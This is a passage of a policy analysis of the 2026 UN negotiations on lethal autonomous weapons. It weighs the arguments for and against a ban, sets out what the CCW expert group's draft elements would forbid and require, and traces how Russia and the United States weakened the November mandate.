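The main official argument against a ban is that it is unnecessary. In September 2026 Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also said that the weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep them under human control. At the opening session the previous day, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia complained that countries and campaigners use humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify bans on weapons.

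Russia is right that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon. But it has an interest in the conclusion, and it spoke only two months after the drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its claim about reduced harm may be true of some weapons, but Russia gave the meeting no figures to support it.

Later in the same session, Austria said that rapid technological change left no time to lose, and that states needed legal clarity because a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. A day earlier it had called a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Its strongest argument concerns interpretation. If each government decides for itself how much human control is enough, two armies can use the same drone in the same way and disagree about whether that use is lawful or a crime.

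The American position unintentionally supports Austria. The United States, Russia and Israel all maintain that existing law is sufficient, Reuters reported in November 2026, and the United States prefers guidance to binding rules. Yet the American delegate told the September meeting that the expert group had run out of time to agree how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a state should review a modified one. The law may be adequate with only these details left to settle, but they would decide whether many actual attacks were legal. States have therefore agreed on less than the claim that existing law is sufficient implies.

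States have also made special rules for weapons that the general law already covered. Anti-personnel mines were subject to the duty of distinction long before the Mine Ban Treaty. A specific prohibition removes the need to argue about each attack, and it can apply before anyone has died. But it also forbids uses that would have been lawful and harmless to civilians.

### The harm a ban might do

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin argued that machines don't panic, tire or seek revenge, and that because they don't need to protect themselves, they can hold fire until a target is confirmed. He pointed to a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines serving in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians. He did not claim that the machines of the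 time were good enough, and he later supported a moratorium until they were. But if machines become better than soldiers at sparing civilians, a permanent ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

Arkin's comparison fits a soldier at a checkpoint better than it fits the war in Ukraine. In Ukraine, the alternative to an autonomous drone is usually a remotely controlled one, whose pilot is kilometres from the target and has much less reason to panic than an infantryman. Remote control already provides some of the calm that Arkin hoped machines would bring. Removing emotion also removes the mercy that can lead a soldier to refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

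Sauer adds that soldiers are less likely to all make the same mistake at once. If an update makes drones mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, every drone with that update will make the mistake until someone notices. Even if drones make fewer errors on average, their disasters could therefore be rarer but much larger. Arkin could answer that engineers can repair a fault in a whole fleet at once, while no army has managed to stop all its soldiers from acting in anger.

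The military case against a ban is that one person can direct dozens or hundreds of autonomous weapons, which react faster than remotely controlled ones and have no control link to jam. Control links matter a great deal in Ukraine, where drones cause 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Russia’s faith in ‘error-free’ killer robots* (2026). Autonomous weapons can also replace people in dangerous places. In September 2026 Fedorov, the former Ukrainian defence minister, launched an "Army of Robots" and set the goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

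Much of the saving in soldiers' lives doesn't require a machine to choose targets. A remotely controlled ground robot also keeps a soldier out of a trench, and a fibre-optic cable lets an operator keep control despite jamming. Autonomy adds the ability to keep fighting with few pilots and no communications link. That is a smaller benefit than "saving soldiers' lives" suggests, but it could be decisive for an outnumbered army. Losing the link also creates new weaknesses. Iran apparently captured an American drone in 2011 by feeding it false satellite-navigation signals.

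The argument that Ukraine's survival justifies using battlefield AI rests on this military case. The government-run UNITED24 Media asks whether a country fighting for its existence should have to justify using it at all. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, tells the outlet that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". The argument is made on Ukraine's behalf more than it is declared policy, since the defence ministry's rules still require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception.

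Hoskins's remark is plausible as a prediction, but as a justification it would excuse nearly every government at war, since nearly all can claim that their survival is at stake. Humanitarian law also deliberately binds the victim of an aggression as well as the aggressor. The argument further depends on which side gains more from autonomy. If autonomy helps Russia, with its larger stocks and reported lead in mass use, as much as it helps Ukraine, then a ban that both obeyed would not leave Ukraine worse off, though one that only Ukraine obeyed plainly would.

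### Whether a ban would bind the wrong states

Anderson and Waxman argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that a ban would fail. Weapons become autonomous in small steps, so there is no obvious point at which a permitted weapon becomes a prohibited one. They thought states that rarely fight would sign readily, while those most likely to build the weapons would stay out or cheat. They preferred that the United States and its allies develop standards gradually, through legal reviews of new weapons and published policies. They also opposed a ban because they believed autonomy might reduce civilian harm.

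One objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. If they do, a ban that everyone obeyed would be the worst kind, because it would remove all of that benefit. Another objection is that only careful armies would obey a ban. If the weapons endanger civilians, that might be the worst kind of ban, since it would leave the weapons to those least concerned about civilians. But anyone who relies on this second objection has conceded that a universally obeyed ban could be good.

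Some governments that are open to binding rules also worry about who would join. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of building the weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Computer Weekly expects the major military powers to refuse, and recommends non-binding norms and bilateral understandings as a quicker way to keep humans in control. Recent evidence suggests that states dislike being bound when a dangerous neighbour is not. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that several European countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia.

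Human Rights Watch replies that a clear prohibition creates a stigma that can influence even armed groups and states outside the treaty. India warned the September meeting against stigmatising emerging technologies. A stigma can make exports embarrassing and persuade engineers or investors to stay away. It works less well on a government that already faces sanctions and expects to lose territory if it gives up the weapon. The argument that a ban would bind the wrong states is therefore serious during a war with Russia, but it doesn't show that a ban would be useless among states at peace.

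### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts, although the relevant facts are hard to obtain.

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Machines misidentify civilians more often than people do | Error rates of software and of human pilots on the same combat footage | Armies keep the footage secret, and enemies change their disguises |
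| Automated forces escalate faster | Many war games, played with and without human approval of attacks | Players know that nobody will die |
| Autonomy saves the defender's soldiers | Losses in similar units with autonomous and with remotely controlled drones | Commanders may give the new drones to their best units |
| A ban would slow the spread to armed groups | Time that earlier weapons took to reach such groups, with and without a treaty | The weapons differ in cost and complexity |
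| Only scrupulous states would comply | Conduct of members and non-members of earlier weapons treaties | States may join because they did not want the weapon anyway |

Researchers could also test whether existing law is clear enough by asking military lawyers from different countries to judge the same attacks and comparing their answers. Wide disagreement would support Austria's position, and close agreement would support the position of Russia and the United States.

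No measurement can settle whether a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity. Surveys could show how many people think so, which is relevant to the Martens Clause's reference to public conscience, but a majority can be wrong about ethics. Whether there is a responsibility gap is partly a factual question, because tests can measure how predictable a weapon is. How predictable it must be before a commander can fairly be blamed for what it does is a moral and legal judgement.

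Arkin and the campaigners who warn about misidentification disagree about how the error rate of machines compares with that of people. If the software became accurate enough, a campaign based only on misidentification would lose its case, but objections based on dignity and escalation would remain. The published figures do not yet favour either side. UNITED24 Media reports success rates of up to 95% for AI-assisted Ukrainian interceptor drones, but these drones attack aircraft, so the figure does not measure how often similar software would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

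## What the draft rules would forbid

Governments still disagree about whether the world needs new rules on autonomous weapons, but they have agreed on what such rules could contain. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss and draft these rules, adopted a "set of elements" by consensus. The UN's disarmament office lists the group's report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The elements are not binding, and if states turned them into a treaty unchanged, most existing autonomous weapons would stay legal. The treaty would mainly forbid uses that humanitarian law already forbids, and would require people to keep some control over the rest.

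### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group worked on a running draft for more than two years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Paragraph 25 of the September text keeps the core of this definition. According to the United Nations transcript, before the Group adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that members understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole description, and that neither a weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters.

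Some military powers had wanted a narrower definition. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that in the debate of 31 August, China asked to limit the term to systems designed to kill people. Russia wanted to add that the attack must cause a person's death. Under China's wording, the rules would not have covered a drone designed to destroy trucks, even if it could also attack their drivers. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

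A test of capability is also easier to enforce than a test of the designer's purpose, because an engineer with a captured drone and its software can find out what it can do, while the purpose may appear only in company files. The capability test works well for drones whose autonomy is a software setting, because a drone that has the autonomous mode is capable of using it. The drawback is that the definition is very broad. Chile pointed out that a weapon can fall under it without containing artificial intelligence, and China objected to including technologies that have existed for a long time.

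### The dispute over a "specific group of targets"

Under the December draft, a weapon still counted as autonomous when an operator set the parameters of its targets, and there was no exception for weapons that a person aims at a chosen target. By August, paragraph 25 had a second sentence, which excludes a system when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood the purpose as excluding "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch and have been in use for decades.

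Several delegations thought the word "group" could make the exception too broad. Pakistan argued that soldiers usually define a group by its characteristics, so if "all tanks" counted as a specific group, the exception would cancel the sentence before it and the definition would capture "very little". The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, so that a human would have to pick each object. Bangladesh supported this, according to the United Nations transcript, because it wanted human control to extend beyond choosing a category. Russia rejected the change. In den Bosch also preferred "specific group of targets", because the ICRC's wording would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make "group" superfluous.

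He kept his word order and answered the objection in a statement he put on record on 4 September. A specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category or class, and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the weapon is autonomous. An order to destroy the five tanks parked in an orchard would fall under the exception, while an order to destroy any tank east of a river would not.

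This reading closes most of the loophole, but it depends on a chair's statement. Courts can consult a treaty's preparatory work when its wording is ambiguous, so the statement would carry some weight if a treaty repeated the paragraph. A government accused of a violation could still argue that the wording allows more than this reading does.

Brazil raised a different problem, which the chair's statement does not address. A loitering munition might search for one designated vehicle for hours or days. By the time it attacks, the vehicle could be parked in a market or carrying a family. Brazil wanted the exception to apply only if people had also chosen the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland agreed, because an operator's assessment of a target "degrades over time".

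The exception also complicates the capability test, because whether a person determined the target can change from one attack to the next, even if the drone's ability to select targets does not. The same drone could fall outside the definition when its pilot marks a truck and inside it when the pilot sends it out to find one.

### Prohibitions that mostly repeat existing law

The December draft contains three prohibitions on use. The first covers autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. The second covers weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The third prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or civilian objects.

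A commander who broke any of these prohibitions would already be breaking humanitarian law, which forbids attacking civilians and causing unnecessary suffering. The second prohibition adds the most because it applies the general rule to unpredictability, the typical weakness of autonomous weapons. But it relies on humanitarian law to determine how much a commander must foresee, so it sets no stricter standard. The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but asked for additions, including a ban on weapons that target people, so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law.

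The December draft contained the rule most useful to inspectors, that states "shall refrain from" manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed this paragraph on 3 September and left the issue to possible future negotiations. He explained to delegates, according to the United Nations transcript of that day, that some could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

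Without that paragraph, the prohibitions cover only how an army uses a weapon. They would not stop a factory from building any number of drones that hunt people in towns, or a government from storing and exporting them, so inspectors could visit every depot in the country and find no violation.

### The duties of human control

For weapons that the text does not prohibit, it would require human judgement and control. The December draft lists measures through which states should ensure this:

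- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations that apply.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out on its own.
- A bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human, for example through machine learning during the mission.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

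It also had a fifth measure, which would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC wrote in August that the restriction to objects military by nature had since been removed, and asked for its return. In den Bosch's August suggestions left out the limit on the number of attacks. The United Nations transcript of the debate on human control shows that the ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking him to restore it.

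None of these limits is numerical. The ICRC told the meeting that the measures set no maximum area or time. One army might let a drone search a square five kilometres wide for twenty minutes, while another might allow a square fifty kilometres wide for ten hours. The second drone would have 100 times the area and 30 times as long to search it, but both commanders could say they had limited the operation.

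States also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. The ICRC considered all of them necessary for every autonomous weapon, although their details would vary. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or accept that a state had to meet all of them. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" could turn essential safeguards into options. If a treaty left open whether every measure was required, a state that ignored one could claim to have achieved control through the others.

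States disputed the word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to "human judgment and control" because the older phrase might suggest that someone must supervise the weapon continuously. It said people can also exercise judgment through a system's design and mission planning. The United Kingdom liked the new order too, and in den Bosch used it when he presented the final report. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. The new phrase makes it easier to count a technical restriction, such as a boundary programmed before launch, as a form of control.

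### What the last week removed

Austria complained a week later about "important paragraphs deleted" and said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Austria and Human Rights Watch had both wanted a stronger outcome, but the chair's explanation of the missing paragraph on manufacturing supports part of their account. Austria still called the agreement on core elements "no minor feat".

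According to Human Rights Watch, the final version removes references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of the weapons. It also narrows the applicable law from all international law to humanitarian law, and omits the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A weapon is traceable if people can reconstruct afterwards what it did and why. That requirement would have meant that an army had to explain why it had no usable records after a suspicious attack. In den Bosch said that the remaining measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons, which is more useful to a commander planning an attack than to someone investigating it later.

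Turkey accepted the report but read a list of reservations into the record. It said the elements created no new obligations and that provisions worded with "must" bound each state only to its existing obligations. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it may consider itself less bound than Austria by the same provision. It also said the text does not require constant direct human control and that a weapon may act autonomously, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters a human authorised earlier.

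Turkey also opposes using the Group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, and it said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Without the code, an inspector often could not tell whether a Turkish drone such as the Kargu-2 selects its own targets. Several other drone producers would probably take the same position on their software.

### Four weapons under the text

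The draft rules would not forbid the Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, although it is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 when in automatic mode. In that mode it identifies, selects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. The crew has not determined a specific target, since the gun will fire at anything that matches its settings. It normally destroys objects and not people, but the text expressly includes weapons used in that way. The gun would still be allowed because at sea the crew can foresee what it is likely to hit, its range restricts the area, and the crew can switch it off.

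The gun is too fast for some stricter versions of human control. Singapore cited air defence when it opposed a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Under the agreed text, a navy could probably continue to decide only when to switch on the automatic mode. A future treaty could also exempt such guns altogether, because paragraph 25 leaves room for exempting certain types of system.

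The pilot of a Lupynis drone marks one vehicle before the software takes over and homes in on it. Because a person has chosen the specific target, this use falls outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the radio link fails on the way. France told the Group that humanitarian law covers cases in which a human, rather than the system, does the targeting. The pilot therefore still has to distinguish an army vehicle from a civilian one, but none of the draft's special duties would apply. If the software switches to a similar car beside the first, it attacks a target that nobody chose, and the draft would still not treat the weapon as autonomous.

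**A drone sent to find any tank in an area** is an autonomous weapon by the chair's explanation, because its software selects individual tanks from a class, but its use could still be lawful. A commander would probably satisfy every requirement by limiting the search to a few square kilometres and half an hour on a stretch of front that civilians have left. The attack could be unlawful in a town where the software might confuse a tank with an excavator, because the commander cannot limit its effects.

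The chair's explanation does not fully resolve Just Security's case of the drone swarm and the scattered tank formation. The chair gives a particular formation as an example of a specific group, so the attack would at first fall outside the definition. It would come under the definition if the drones went on to attack tanks that were never part of the formation, and the commander might not know when that happened.

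**Software that proposes targets for human approval.** A targeting program can be part of an autonomous weapon even if it runs on a computer far from the missile. Russia wanted the definition to cover systems whose parts are in separate units, and France read it the same way. But the exception applies if an officer approves each target before anyone fires, because a person has then determined the specific target. A US Senate bill similarly defines "semi-autonomous" weapons to include systems that find potential targets and point them out to operators.

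The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows how much the September text leaves out. Whether AI helped select the school is disputed, but the answer would make little difference under the text. If a person approved the school as a target, the duties of control over autonomous weapons would not apply, whether the suggestion came from a program or from an analyst using an old map. The attackers would still have had the ordinary duty to do everything feasible to check what the building was. The text's special rules would apply only if a system had selected and attacked the school without a person's approval.

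The December draft asks states to reduce "automation bias", the tendency of people to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. The measure applies to autonomous weapons, which may operate with nobody there to approve a suggestion. It would have been useful for software that proposes targets, because officers who approve dozens of computer-generated targets a day are more exposed to the bias. But that software falls outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon.

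### What an inspector could test and what only a court could

An inspector can check compliance with a phrase in the draft rules if the evidence is in a machine or its records. If compliance depends on what people knew or whether their judgement was reasonable, a court has to decide.

| Phrase or duty | Evidence needed | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging | The weapon and its software | Inspector |
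| Deactivation or self-destruction | A demonstration, or the design and code | Inspector |
| No significant change to the mission without a human | Code and mission logs | Inspector for the change; court for "significant" |
| Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Mission settings | Inspector for their existence; court for their adequacy |
| People determined a "specific" target or group | Orders, target-lock records, testimony | Inspector in clear cases; otherwise court |
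| Effects anticipated and limited as the law requires | Test results and what the commander knew | Court |
| "Context-appropriate" human judgement and control | The whole attack and its circumstances | Court |

Most of the phrases that inspectors could test describe features that a lawful autonomous weapon may also have. Inspectors who prove that a drone can choose its own targets have shown that the rules apply to it, but whether it is prohibited depends on the judgements in the last rows of the table. A missing deactivation mechanism comes closest to a violation that an inspector could prove alone, although a state might answer that the mechanism was only recommended.

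The December draft provides for no international inspectors or special court. It leaves states to investigate incidents through their own "internal mechanisms", so the army that launched a drone would hold most of the evidence about it. Numerical limits would help outsiders identify violations more than additional adjectives would. If a treaty set a maximum search time of thirty minutes, a recovered mission file showing a ten-hour search would prove a violation. Under the present wording, states could still argue about whether ten hours counted as a limit.

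## Negotiation by consensus in the UN weapons convention

The elements that states agreed in September 2026 have no legal force, and any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block the others from turning them into a treaty. Russia used that power in November, at a conference where most governments wanted to begin treaty negotiations. The conference instead agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

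### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state accepts it.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody formally objects. This also applies to procedure, so one government can stop a meeting from adopting its agenda. Many other international bodies can settle such disputes by a majority vote. Magnus Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Løvold (2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who thinks consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement".

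One benefit of consensus is that it makes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which all belong to the CCW, more willing to discuss their weapons there, because the other members cannot outvote them.

The convention offers little help with enforcement. It has no inspectors and no body that can rule on an accusation. Its strongest enforcement provisions are in the protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, which obliges parties to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. In 2006 the parties added a compliance procedure for the whole convention, based on consultation, governments' reports on their own compliance and a pool of experts who can advise parties. A government that wanted to hide autonomous attacks would risk little by taking part. A new protocol could include stronger provisions, but any party could veto those too.

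The parties last agreed on a protocol in 2003. It covers explosive remnants of war and is mainly about cleanup after a war. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats *The Guardian*'s statement that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, which is true only if the 2003 protocol is excluded.

### From the first talks to the September report

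Experts from the CCW's member states first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2016 the parties decided to set up the Group of Governmental Experts, and in 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirmed that humanitarian law applies to the weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, but created no new obligations. The Sixth Review Conference ended in 2021 without an agreement on rules, notably because of Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International's *Geneva*.

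In 2023 all the parties agreed that the Group would formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording postponed the main disagreement, over whether the instrument should be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so governments on both sides could work on the same text.

The Group then met formally for 30 days over three years. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries supported using it as one. The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the late deletions that Austria and Human Rights Watch criticised. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation that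 attributes deletions to American and Russian representatives. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which makes the campaigners' account more credible.

### What governments wanted in November

The CCW's parties usually hold a review conference every five years to decide what to work on next. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a proposal for the seventh conference. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposed schedule of 25 negotiating days in 2027, after which the Group would deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal listed no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the September elements.

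Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version on 23 October. His draft called for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Both plans would have committed states to negotiate a binding text.

The table shows where other governments stood. Its sources are the transcript of September's preparatory meeting and Stanciuc's article *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico and NPR.

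| State | Position in autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new restrictions; the Group should remain a forum for discussion | United Nations |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines | Stanciuc |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, reached by consensus | United Nations |
| India | More time for deliberation, and no parallel set of rules elsewhere | United Nations |
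| Israel, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats | Stanciuc |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts | Stanciuc |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol | Stanciuc |

The Europeans were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol within a year, France and Germany would accept something looser, and Britain, according to second-hand accounts, resisted binding rules. In public, Britain's delegate had said in September only that the next mandate should command broad support and preserve the consensus already achieved.

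Of the major powers, China has the least clear position. It told the September meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, which could mean a treaty or a set of guidelines. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists China with Israel, Russia and the United States among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition. China has thus tried to narrow the rules without openly opposing them, so it can wait while Russia blocks them.

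In September the US delegate went beyond a simple refusal and asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions a year, and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. Such exchanges could help anyone who later has to judge whether an attack was lawful. But Austria had already told the same meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the issues left open in the Group's last week. Panama said that if the Group was only going to repeat ten years of discussion, it should meet for no more than five days.

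### The dispute over who may speak

The conference nearly failed before it reached any of these questions. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on the CCW's existing protocols broke down because Russia would not accept their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the slot to end if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition.

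Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States and Britain also objected, although both were reluctant to accept the treaty that many observers wanted.

When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other delegations met informally instead, without the observers.

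The parties had met informally before to get around Russian objections. At a session of the expert group in early 2022, the Brazilian chair switched to an informal format after Russia had blocked procedural decisions for two days. Stop Killer Robots complained at the time that this ended the recording and live streaming of the debate. The annual meeting in November 2023 also went ahead informally after Russia objected to observers, and still produced the mandate on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The same happened a year later, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes. By 2025 the parties were struggling to find a president for the Review Conference, until Switzerland's ambassador, Julien Thöni, took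 the post.

Russia has a separate quarrel with the EU and had disrupted meetings about mines for the same reason, so the dispute was not just a trick to stop a treaty. It still took up delegates' time and distracted the public from which governments were weakening the text.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

At the start of the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) describes how delegates weakened the plan in the last two days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

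| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | The main parts of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
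| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold's employer wants a treaty, and he was describing a closed meeting, but the conference president, Thöni, supports his central point. Thöni said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that states had settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). There was also a rumour among delegates that Russia's chief negotiator had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If it was true, the concessions made overnight could not have won Russia's consent to "negotiate".

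A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday evening that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The negotiators announced the result at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then report back. Jurist, a legal news service, explains that states will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision will again require consensus, so Russia and the United States will each have another veto.

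"Elaborate" is a weaker word here, but it doesn't rule out a treaty. In 2019 a General Assembly resolution that Russia itself sponsored set up a committee to "elaborate" an international convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. Changing "protocol" to "instrument" was more damaging, because a protocol is binding by definition, while an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of recommendations.

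Governments and campaigners disagreed about how much they had lost. Switzerland called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that "at least it remains a possibility". That seems fair. The Group has two years, much less than the five that the United States requested, and it now has to draft an instrument rather than elements of one. But the mandate gives opponents no reason to drop their 2026 objections by 2028.

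Russia could have let the other states negotiate and then declined to join their protocol. It may be resisting because it expects even a treaty it has not joined to do it some harm, for example by giving other governments an agreed standard for condemning its drones. That would support the campaigners' argument about stigma. Alternatively, it may be blocking because doing so has few diplomatic consequences for a government that most of Europe already treats as an adversary.

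### The General Assembly votes

Votes in the UN General Assembly show more clearly how isolated the opponents are. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold does not name the states that abstained, but China, India, Turkey and Britain evidently did not vote against.

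The committee had passed a similar resolution in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed that one too, although the United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Russia and India were among the five states that voted against the 2023 resolution, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained.

The 163 votes cannot be counted as 163 governments in favour of a ban, because the resolution called for "an instrument", the same vague word used in the November mandate, and a state that wanted guidelines could vote for it. Stop Killer Robots' own count at the Review Conference was lower, as the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* indicates, and Jurist notes that it included states that were merely open to negotiating such an instrument. Løvold's figure of 130 countries that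 have signalled support for a treaty also includes support expressed outside that conference.

Even the lower count of 98 states would have been enough to adopt the mandate under an ordinary two-thirds rule, which would require 86 of the CCW's 128 parties. This assumes that all 98 are parties to the convention and would have voted as the campaign expects.

### Ways round the veto

The least drastic way to avoid a veto is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets any party propose an additional protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on it. Panama suggested in September that states explore this option. States could start negotiations this way without Russia's permission, but they probably could not finish them, because Article 8 also requires them to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus.

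States could instead ask the General Assembly for a mandate. Every UN member could attend the negotiations and propose amendments, but a vote could settle disputes. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, was adopted this way. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India were among those that abstained.

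The Assembly also mandated the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted to adopt it. But no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty.

The remaining option is to negotiate outside the UN's bodies, as governments did for landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. The deadline surprised even Canada's allies. Austria drafted the text, and states that wanted a ban refined it over several meetings, with the ICRC and campaigners closely involved.

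Final negotiations on the mine ban treaty took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for an exception for its mines in Korea and a delay before the ban took effect. The other states refused, so the United States withdrew its proposals, and the others adopted the treaty the next day. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, but not Russia or China, which had some of the largest stocks of mines.

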